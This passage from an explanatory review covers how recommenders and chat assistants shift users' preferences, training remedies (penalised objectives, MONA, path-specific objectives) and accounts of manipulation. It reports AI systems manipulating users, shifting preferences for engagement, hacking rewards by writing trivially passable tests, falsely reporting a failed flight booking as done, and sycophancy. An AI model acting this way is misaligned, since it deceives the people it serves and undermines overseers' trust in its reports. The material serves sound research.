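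The newest simulations use language models to play the users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon* (2026) gives each simulated user a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on what it has seen. It compares recommenders that generate their suggestions, as Kuaishou's OneRec does, with traditional ones as each learns from the user behaviour it has produced. It measures how varied the recommendations are and how much the generative models concentrate on a few of their internal item codes. Both measures describe what users are shown, which a feed can narrow without any incentive to change the users.

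Simulated users like these could allow a stricter test of user tampering. A researcher could train one recommender on users whose interests respond to what they see and another on users whose interests stay fixed, then compare the two policies, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation requires. Researchers can't run this test on a live platform because they can't switch off the effect of recommendations on people. But however elaborate the simulated users are, their design or training determines how their interests change, so the result would apply to real people only if they respond similarly.

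## Which changes in preferences are harmful, and whether training can avoid them

A *preference shift* is a change that a system causes in what a user wants or chooses. Every recommender causes some, if only because people grow to like things they would never have found on their own. To call a shift harmful, one has to judge the person's new preferences worse than some other set, and the hard part is choosing that set.

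In one invented case, a music app starts adding jazz to the playlists of a listener who has never cared for it, and a year later she plays it every evening. In another, a news feed shows a moderate reader increasingly angry political posts, and a year later he looks for them himself. Suppose both people now use their app more and say in a survey that they are happy with it. Most people would welcome the first change and worry about the second, but the two cases are identical on the measures that companies usually collect.

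### What to compare a change with

The simplest standard is to judge a change by the person's initial preferences. This gives the expected answer for the reader, who would have disliked his present feed when he was a moderate. But it also counts against the music app, because an evening of jazz rates poorly by the listener's old tastes. And if the reader had grown angry on another platform before anyone measured his preferences, a feed that calmed him down would score badly.

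Initial preferences are also hard to measure because a feed may never have given people a chance to show them, as the sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests. The listener's clicks could look the same whether the app shifted her taste towards jazz or discovered that she had liked it all along.

Another standard compares the person's preferences with those they would have had without the system. This allows for ordinary change, since people age, move house and make new friends. But the music app's influence still counts as harmful if the listener would never have found jazz by herself, and the news feed's does not if the reader's colleagues and television would have made him just as angry. "Without the system" could also mean no feed, a feed in date order, a rival's feed or posts picked at random, and each might have left him with different politics. In *Constructive Alignment*,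 Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone's path already contains harm, such as addiction or discrimination. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for a teaching system.

The most appealing standard is the person's *considered preferences*, meaning what they endorse on reflection, but the answer can depend on whether they reflect before or after the change. The listener is glad she found jazz. The reader may be glad too, and explain that the feed opened his eyes. If we judge by his later preferences, any sufficiently thorough conversion passes. If we use earlier preferences instead, we must also use the listener's, from before she had heard enough jazz to judge it well.

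One approach is to count only changes that come from well-informed reflection. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) takes roughly this approach to changes in people's moral preferences, arguing that an AI system should follow later decisions that reflect well-formed preferences. The system might ignore a change if people had stopped weighing all the information in front of them. Applying this rule requires knowing why each change happened, which click logs don't record.

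All three standards also leave out other people. The reader's anger may harm his neighbours more than it harms him. Anger is not itself a sign of harm, since accurate reports of a real scandal ought to make readers angry. The two cases probably differ partly in how the change came about, including whether it relied on deception, and comparing preferences before and after cannot show that.

### Estimating shifts and penalising them

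Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, turn the first two standards into a training objective for recommenders. They propose forecasting how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before it is released, and penalising shifts that differ too much from ones that seem safe.

The model represents a person's preferences at time t as a vector u_t, which is a list of numbers, and each item as a vector x of the same length. The item's value to the person is u_t · x, the sum of the products of the matching entries. If the two entries stand for jazz and pop, a listener with preferences (0.1, 0.9) gives a pure jazz album, (1, 0), a value of 0.1. If her preferences later shift to (0.8, 0.6), she gives the same album a value of 0.8. The recommender offers a selection of items, the person is more likely to choose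 those with higher values, and the person's preferences then change a little.

Nobody can observe a person's preferences, u_t, directly, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on records of what recommenders selected and what people chose. From a person's history, the network produces a probability distribution over their next preferences. A fixed formula turns that distribution into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what people chose. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it make a selection, use the network to simulate the person's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. The formula linking preferences to choices is an assumption, and the researchers argue that without one it would be too difficult to infer preferences from choices.

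*Safe shifts* are preference changes that a designer is prepared to trust without defining what a good preference is. The researchers try two candidates, the first of which is no change from the initial preferences, u₀. The second is the "natural" shift, which ideally means how the person would change if they could see and weigh all the available content. No data on such a person exists, so the researchers substitute the preferences the user would develop under a recommender that picks at random, written u_t^rnd.

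The penalised objective scores each chosen item x_t three times and adds the results:

u_t · x_t + ν₁(u₀ · x_t) + ν₂(u_t^rnd · x_t)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the safe shifts count, and in the experiments all three terms count equally. A recommender can raise the first term by changing the person's preferences, but it cannot influence u₀ or u_t^rnd. It does best by choosing items that suit the person now and would also have suited them under the two safe alternatives.

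Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. Users also drifted towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. The table gives the average total for each recommender when it trained directly on these users.

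| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one by driving users into one region of the circle. Judged by users' initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing scored −0.08. The penalty raised that score to 6.21 but reduced engagement by about 30%, to 5.28. No company would readily give up that much engagement, but the size of the loss depends on how much engagement a recommender can gain in this simulation by shifting users' preferences.

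A real company can't observe users' preferences directly, so it would have to train on the learned model of users. The penalty still worked under that condition, raising the sum from 3.36 to 15.52. However, the model's estimates made the unpenalised long-horizon recommender in the table look much safer than it was. Its estimated score by natural shifts was 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The estimates still ranked the penalised recommender higher.

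The researchers acknowledge that they chose the set-up so that a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The experiment shows that a penalty can restrain such a system, but not whether real feeds offer the same opportunity to shift preferences. The penalised recommender also scored best on a measure it had been trained to maximise, so its high score doesn't establish that users were better off.

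The random recommender is also a questionable stand-in for natural preference change. In this simulation, users shown random content drifted towards the region opposite the one the trained recommenders favoured. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) describes an earlier model in which everyone sees the same randomly chosen content and the population still splits into two opposed camps. If people respond like that, a random feed could also make the reader angry, and his anger would then count as natural.

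### Short-sighted training as a remedy

Myopic training is a simpler approach that removes the incentive to change users, because no recommendation gets credit for what a changed user does later, but it may not prevent the change. In the simulation, the unpenalised myopic recommender still shifted users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less strongly, because the items with the highest immediate reward also changed users.

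A short horizon can even favour bad influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses clickbait as an example. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that counts only the next click always serves it, while a system with a longer horizon would take the lost trust into account. Shortening the horizon does prevent influence that takes many steps, and it removes the incentive for influence that is rewarded only later, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harms. Which effect matters more depends on the product.

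*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that is meant to keep foresight while removing the incentive. Training counts only the reward for the current step, which combines the immediate result with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens. In the music app, an editor might rate an album as a good introduction to jazz. The app would be rewarded for that rating at once and would get nothing extra if the listener came back the next day.

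The paper uses the causal diagrams described earlier to prove that a system trained this way has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards. In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so simple that any code would pass. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but wrote better code.

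The method doesn't stop the system from taking a bad action that earns approval by itself, such as giving a flattering answer, and the system still has an incentive to impress the overseer. The researchers do not recommend the method for current systems, because it also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee and because they consider today's risks limited. They did not test it on a recommender.

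Pinterest's ranker resembles MONA only superficially, because its signs of long-term value came from users' actual return visits. MONA excludes that kind of learning from outcomes, and Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking can return when approval depends on outcomes.

### Leaving preferences out of the calculation

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from the problem that it is hard to specify which preferences are good. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, and they give political beliefs as a possible example. They remove the reward for changing such beliefs, so they don't have to define the right ones.

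A *path-specific objective* counts only the clicks that recommendations get directly, not those they get by changing the user's preferences. To compute it, the designer estimates how many clicks a recommendation would get if preferences developed as they would have under some default action. In the earlier feed of 30 posts, starting with seven opposing posts led to more clicks only because it changed the user's preferences. The objective excludes those extra clicks, so a system trained on it has no incentive to start with the opposing posts.

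In an example from the paper, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. The path-specific agent evaluates the short path as if nothing it did could move the person, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. A music app designed this way could serve jazz to someone who had learned to love it elsewhere, but would gain nothing by teaching her to love it.

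The researchers then tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Readers' preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Reader loyalty changed at about the same rate as before. The designers intended this, because they considered it legitimate to build loyalty through good service.

Preferences still drifted. The simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a random recommender changed them. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are pushed in many directions by different influences. But they add that if the posts that most interest a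 reader today happen to be the ones that radicalise him, a feed designed only to interest him will radicalise him even without an incentive to do so.

In practice, a company also generally can't determine from experiments alone how much of a recommendation's effect comes from changing users' preferences, except for effects over a single step. It would need further assumptions or a simulator of its users, which again raises the problem of learning an accurate simulator.

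### Keeping preferences where they are

Dean and Morgenstern treat keeping preferences unchanged as the goal itself. In their model, a person's preferences p and an item q are directions, and the person's liking for the item is p · q, which ranges from −1 to 1. After each item, p becomes p + η(p · q)q, rescaled to its original length, where the step size η determines how strongly content affects people. Preferences therefore move towards items the person likes and away from items the person dislikes.

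In this world, the recommender can easily please users by picking any item they like even slightly and showing it repeatedly. With η = 0.1, the listener's liking for jazz rises from 0.2 to 0.47 after ten plays, 0.81 after twenty and 0.96 after thirty. The app gets excellent ratings without learning what she used to enjoy. Across many users, tastes converge towards the nearest available items, and the variety within each group disappears.

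Dean and Morgenstern therefore reward the recommender for p_t · p₀, the match between present and initial preferences. Always showing the closest item doesn't keep this match high, because repetition pulls the person's preferences all the way to that item, but a random mixture of items can. If someone's taste lies midway between jazz and folk, and the two are close enough together, playing each half the time makes the pulls roughly cancel. Dean and Morgenstern prove that with a suitable mixture, the total shortfall from a perfect score grows only logarithmically with the number of recommendations. The proof requires a rich enough set of items, people who become less impressionable over time, and a system that knows their initial preferences.

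The method achieves its goal in the model, but that goal again uses the initial-preferences standard, so the listener never comes to love jazz and a reader who arrives angry stays angry. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* studies users who pursue a similar goal themselves. Under some conditions, those who skip recommendations to protect their views are better off by their own measure, even though they consume less. Its companion paper, *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, cites large surveys in which people report acting strategically towards recommenders. This remedy leaves the choice to users, but it depends on them noticing the drift.

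### When the system can change the standard

Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why these remedies keep running into problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. Their model includes the person's preferences in the state, so the system's actions can change them. Any moment can then have several scores, one for each set of preferences the person has or might come to have.

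In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He values the first showing at −100, but it converts him, and he values each later one at +100. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step therefore has a positive total from the third showing onward. By his original preferences, the system should never show him such material, and by his later ones it always should, so no policy is best by both.

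If the example involved jazz instead of conspiracy theories and kept the same numbers, the mathematics would be identical, but the conversion might look like a good thing. Carroll and colleagues make this point with other stories about the same model, and conclude that the formal structure alone is sometimes not enough to identify the right objective. If two cases have the same structure, a rule based only on preferences can't allow one change and forbid the other.

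The paper compares eight candidate objectives:

| Objective | Preferences used to score each step | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the conversion |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock them in, and can still cause a shift |
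| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Present ones, with no departure from their natural course allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Present ones, one step at a time | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
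| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Training a system on a user's initial preferences can still cause those preferences to shift. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each further step is worth −10 under his new preferences.

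Lengthening the horizon can make the real-time objective worse by creating an incentive to influence the person. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with two sets of preferences and an irreversible switch between them. If the average reward after the switch can exceed the best average without it, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

ParetoUD, short for "Pareto unambiguous desirability", is the researchers' attempt at a cautious rule. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The system then picks a qualifying policy for which any other qualifying policy that is better by some preferences is worse by others. If the listener begins indifferent to jazz, and none of the preferences she might acquire count against it, the app may introduce her to it. The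 rule forbids the angry posts because the moderate reader would have disliked them. But it also forbids introducing the listener to jazz if she begins with even a mild dislike of it, and it forbids calming down a reader who has already become angry and likes his feed that way.

These examples don't prove that every possible objective must fail, and Carroll and colleagues don't estimate how often such failures would occur in practice. The examples do show that better data would not be enough, because they assume complete knowledge of people's preferences and how those preferences change. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wants are changing, and do it acceptably, without a theory of which wants should count.

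### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Most methods still do not address changes in preferences. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalised assistants optimise for the preferences they currently infer, so they fail to account for later changes in the person or in society.

*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a recommender that takes the privileged-reward approach, in which the designers decide which states of mind are good. The recommender normally ranks videos by expected engagement. When someone appears to have been in a bad mood for about three days, a reinforcement-learning policy takes over, with extra reward for helping them recover. In tests on simulated users over 30 days, moods recovered better and engagement stayed high.

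The system's weakness is how it recognises moods. Its designers labelled high interaction and steady viewing as "happy", and a lot of scrolling with little watching as "stressed". In their causal analysis, the strongest influences on next-day happiness were watch time, scrolling time and rising engagement. Under this definition of happiness, rewarding the system for making people happier partly rewards it for keeping them in the app.

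Kanwal and Tran object to ParetoUD because inaction always satisfies it, and they want a rule that can govern influence without trying to eliminate it. They propose maximising an estimate of the person's well-being within several limits. One limit caps the distance between the person's preferences and those they would have had under a chosen baseline, at each step and in total. Another is that the person, looking back with their final preferences, should not much regret what happened. A further limit is that the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences must not become less accurate.

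Together, these limits can prevent more harmful changes than any one of the standards. The converted reader might approve of his conversion, but a cap on how far his preferences can move could still stop it, and so could the limit on false beliefs if the posts had misled him. Of the three limits, only the one on false beliefs depends on something other than the preferences themselves, so it might distinguish him from the jazz listener where a cap on distance can't. That limit would not help if the posts were true but chosen to enrage him.

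As written, the cap can also miss large changes in preferences because it compares only averages. On a simple left–right scale, a feed equally likely to push a moderate to either extreme would leave the average in the middle and so stay within the cap. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch, with no experiments, and leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how much influence to allow.

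## What makes influence manipulative

The jazz listener and the angry news reader may differ mainly in how their software changed them. If the feed misled the reader, or targeted him when he was tired and irritable, many people would object whatever they thought of his new politics. People usually call such influence *manipulation*. They use the word freely about feeds and chat assistants, although philosophers disagree about what it means.

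*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2018, revised March 2026), separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. On this approach, an influence can be manipulative without being wrong on balance, as when an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to find a bomb.

### Persuasion, coercion, nudging and deception

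Rational persuasion offers people reasons that they can examine and reject. Coercion, such as a serious threat, leaves them only one acceptable choice. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) points out that both are open, since we usually know when someone is arguing with us or threatening us. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that rational persuasion uses honest arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, while manipulation works without their full awareness or understanding.

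A nudge changes the setting in which people choose without taking any option away. Susser and colleagues don't regard nutrition labels as manipulative, because the labels are visible and help people think. Putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, since it exploits a bias that diners don't notice, though its benefits might still justify it. Defenders of nudges reply that something has to go at eye level, and a feed likewise has to put something at the top. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival job candidate out of the door.

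Many writers treat deception, which means causing someone to believe something false, as one form of manipulation. Manipulation can also use only true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells the friend about real, recent crashes. This matters for feeds, which mostly select what other people have said, because every post the angry reader saw could have been accurate.

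### Four hard cases

Four invented cases show where definitions of manipulation disagree:

- *The notification.* An app's records show that a woman opens it most readily late at night when she is feeling low, so it sends her notifications then. The messages are true.
- *Autoplay.* A video service starts the next episode after a five-second countdown unless the viewer stops it.
- *The fitness app.* The app calls every run outstanding, however slow, because runners who get praise come back. The runner believes it, keeps running and gets fitter.
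- *The booking.* An assistant tells a customer that it has booked her flight, when in fact the booking failed. A model in one experiment, covered under chat assistants, learned to make false reports of this kind.

### What philosophers count as manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Influence is covert when people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it if they tried to understand their own decision. The vulnerabilities can be biases that nearly everyone has or personal weaknesses, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. In one of their examples, which is close to the notification case, a psychiatrist's advertisements appear only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst.

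Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is plain to see. He borrows the case of Janice, whose father doesn't want her to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are failed attempts at hidden ones, because people who recognise an influence can allow for it. But Klenk also describes Zaire, an online marketer who knows exactly why she sees advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. The advertisements still make her doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also notes an odd consequence of requiring manipulation to be hidden. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride, the appeal no longer counts as manipulation, although the salesman has done nothing different.

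Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising as films portray them, but leaves out Janice, who thinks about her trip before she cancels it. A looser version counts any non-rational influence, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing well for a job interview, which few people would call manipulative. The booking case raises a different problem, because the customer reasons well when she goes to the airport, having every reason to think she has a ticket. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) holds that deception always circumvents rational decision-making, but this is true only if giving someone a false premise counts as circumventing their reasoning.

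In 1996, Noggle described manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in all these ways. The account doesn't cover a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because nagging involves no trickery.

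Nagging fits the idea of manipulation as pressure, which makes refusing harder without making it unreasonable. A doctor who will plainly be upset if a patient refuses a drug applies this kind of pressure. Iago manipulates Othello without it, so pressure can't be the whole of manipulation either, and most of its proponents claim only that it is one variety. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers both but doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle has more recently suggested that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. Other philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation.

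Klenk instead defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. A manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. By this standard, parents who get small children to behave by whatever works are manipulating them. Klenk accepts this result because he doesn't use the word "manipulation" to imply wrongdoing. Those who want the word to express criticism will find his definition too broad.

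The table applies these accounts to the four cases, leaving aside for now whether software can have the intention or attitude that most of the accounts require.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Yes, if she can't easily discover the timing | Only in the loose sense | Doubtful, since the message is true | Slight | Yes |
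| Autoplay | Doubtful, since the countdown is visible | Only in the loose sense | No | Slight, since stopping takes effort | Yes |
| Fitness app | Yes, if she thinks the praise depends on her running | Only in the loose sense | Yes | No | Yes |
| Booking | Yes | No, unless a false premise counts | Yes | No | Yes, if any reassuring reply would have served |

Only Klenk's account clearly covers all four. It would also cover much of what any feed does when its reward doesn't depend on why people click. The music app that introduced the listener to jazz would probably count as manipulative too. Someone who accepts this account still has to work out which manipulation is harmful.

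### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues examine AI systems that might manipulate people without their designers intending it. They describe four criteria that a definition of manipulation could include and the difficulties with each, but they do not settle on one definition.

An *incentive* is a way to gain reward by influencing the person. In the booking case, the system has one if the customer rates the conversation before she gets to the airport, but may not if she rates it after the flight. A system may never learn to act on an incentive it has, and it can also manipulate people without one. For example, a language model can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating novels and internet posts, with no reward for influencing anyone.

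*Intent* here means that something like reasoning or planning about the effect produces the behaviour, which does not imply consciousness. One definition, which the researcher Hal Ashton based on criminal law, requires that the system had an alternative, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to check in systems with no explicit model of the world, including many trained by reinforcement learning.

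Another approach is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. Suppose the woman in the notification case stops opening the app at night and starts opening it whenever she has argued with her sister. If the policy learns to send notifications after arguments, its behaviour depends on influencing her. If it keeps sending them at eleven, the timing may have been a coincidence. A definition that left out intent would count accidents as manipulation, such as a single harmful message a system sent while trying random actions.

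*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. In their view, an influence that people know about and agree to is persuasion, and one they know about but don't agree to is coercion. Janice's case fits neither description, because she knows what her father is doing and doesn't welcome it, but she could still go to New York. It is also unclear what people have to be unaware of. A viewer can see the autoplay countdown without knowing how the company chose its length. Asking users about a possible influence is unreliable, since they may be wrong about how the system works, and the question can prompt them to say yes.

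By one definition, a system *harms* a person if they would have been better off on balance had it not acted. Applying this definition requires choosing a baseline, which is also a problem for preference shifts. On this view, the fitness app probably does the runner no harm. Susser and colleagues would disagree, because they hold that manipulation always harms autonomy, meaning a person's capacity to make their own decisions for reasons they recognise as theirs. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes one day without explanation. The person would be glad to lose it but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues instead that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so claims that online manipulation reduces autonomy need evidence.

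Some researchers have treated all intentional influence as manipulative, which let them avoid judging whether it was harmful. Carroll and colleagues object that software that chooses maths exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative. Such software is useful only if it changes what students believe, and students can knowingly ask for that change.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

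The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an algorithm that tries different content, layouts and notifications and keeps those that increase some target, such as purchases or time on a platform. The algorithm could end up using techniques we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though nobody at the company had thought of them.

One view is that influence by these systems isn't manipulation, because manipulation requires an intention. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that the standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which often can't be found in the way algorithms select posts and advertisements. He concludes that the ethics of online influence needs a different basis. Dropping the requirement altogether is also a mistake. In an example from Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, someone triggers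 in a man called Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a past relationship. This bypasses Daniel's reasoning without manipulating him.

A position between these two depends on what a system's behaviour is for. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) argues that YouTube's recommender influences people non-accidentally because it works to maximise engagement, whether or not anyone intended a particular effect. This gives a reason to treat Daniel's case differently from the notification policy. The person who stirred up his desire would presumably have behaved the same way even if this had no effect on him, but the policy would have dropped its late-night messages if they hadn't got the woman to open the app. Training kept them because they worked, much as a human manipulator keeps using a technique that works.

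On this view, a trained policy can manipulate someone even if no person intended it. But a harmful result isn't enough to show manipulation; there must also be evidence that training selected the behaviour for its effect. Even a myopic system, which optimises only for immediate reward, could meet this condition. Carroll and colleagues suggest that some feeds may have learned to promote angry posts and clickbait because these get the next click, though they note that other factors, such as what people choose to write, probably contribute.

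Designers are still responsible. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate through recklessness, by aiming to get someone to do something and not caring how. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute intent to an AI system: from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, or its foreseeable effects. Autoplay doesn't require this step, because people designed the countdown. A company that rewards a system for every opened notification, at any hour, and gives it data about users' moods could reasonably foresee what the system might learn.

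### What interaction adds to a fixed advertisement

Advertisers exploited people's weaknesses long before digital feeds existed. But digital platforms can tailor both what they show each person and when they show it, whereas a roadside poster shows the same picture to every driver who passes. In 2017, as Susser and colleagues recount, an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting in real time when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said that it had never used this information to target advertisements at teenagers. An app could also use this kind of data to leave people alone at such moments, if its reward favoured that.

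Interaction also lets a system influence people in small steps, like the polarising sequences in the simulated feed. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a long video series that people keep watching because of the hours they have already spent on it. No single episode needs to be misleading. According to Susser and colleagues, Uber has used a similar pull on drivers by reminding those who try to log off how close they are to an earnings goal.

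A system that records responses can also target the people who respond. Suppose a late-night notification keeps 20 people in every 1,000 awake for an extra hour and merely annoys the rest. An advertiser who had to show everyone the same message would probably give up on the idea, but a policy can send the notification only to those 20, every night. Averaged over all 1,000 people, the extra use is 72 seconds a night, so a test that reports only the average would not show that a few people are each staying up an extra hour.

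### Measuring manipulation in chat assistants

Outside researchers can rarely study manipulation in feeds, because the companies own the systems and have little reason to publish evidence of it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking them later whether they approve of how they have changed. Chat assistants are easier to study, since researchers can recruit people to talk to them.

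The largest test described here is from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). It distinguishes *process harm*, the harm a manipulative technique does by undermining someone's reasoning, even if the technique fails, from *outcome harm*, which depends on whether the person's beliefs or behaviour change for the worse. The experiments therefore measured how often the model used manipulative techniques separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

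The experiments covered three subjects. In public policy, participants considered a proposal relevant to their country. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements. Everyone gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. They also had chances to act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. The researchers invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

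About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to win them over. For one group, the instructions called for specific manipulative techniques. For the other, they didn't call for manipulation, and they barred the model from deceiving people or inventing misinformation.

A second language model then checked the public-policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instruction was to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not.

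More manipulation did not reliably change more minds. In public policy, the model changed beliefs more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, both with and without explicit instructions to manipulate, and the two versions did not differ significantly. The model had its greatest effect in finance, where the instructions to manipulate strengthened existing beliefs more often but did not significantly increase the number of people who switched sides or staked their own bonus. The effects were weakest in health, where the model without those instructions strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did.

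People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other people or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons, so they don't establish which techniques work. Results from India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action in public policy and health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

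The measure of changed minds includes people whom the model won over with good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". The comparison with the cards doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the content also differed and the health cards were unusually convincing. The 8.8% figure doesn't show how often Gemini manipulates people in ordinary use, since even that version had a covert goal. The study shows what a model can do on instruction in one conversation, and the model didn't learn from its participants. The risk from reinforcement learning is that a system discovers such techniques from rewards over many conversations.

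### What users notice

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied covertness from the user's perspective. They adapted the idea of *dark patterns*, which are interface designs that mislead or pressure people, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. In a language model, the pattern lies in the wording of its replies. Their definition includes patterns that emerge from training as well as those that designers intend.

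They showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with two chatbot replies, one containing a dark pattern and one neutral. Participants readily noticed false claims of authority, sexualised role-play, commercial bias, intrusive questions and unfounded agreement. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. The fitness app's praise would be similarly easy to miss. People using a real assistant may notice less than the participants did, because they have no neutral reply for comparison. The sample is too small to estimate how often people miss each pattern.

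Some participants blamed the companies and developers, some blamed the model, and some blamed the users. Many thought the responsibility was shared or unclear. Most resisted replies they saw as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred them because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining. If people like these rate an assistant's answers, they reward manipulative replies.

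## Chat assistants trained on users' approval

An assistant trained on its users' ratings can learn *feedback gaming*, which is getting positive feedback from users in ways that don't serve them. The best-known form is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good advice.

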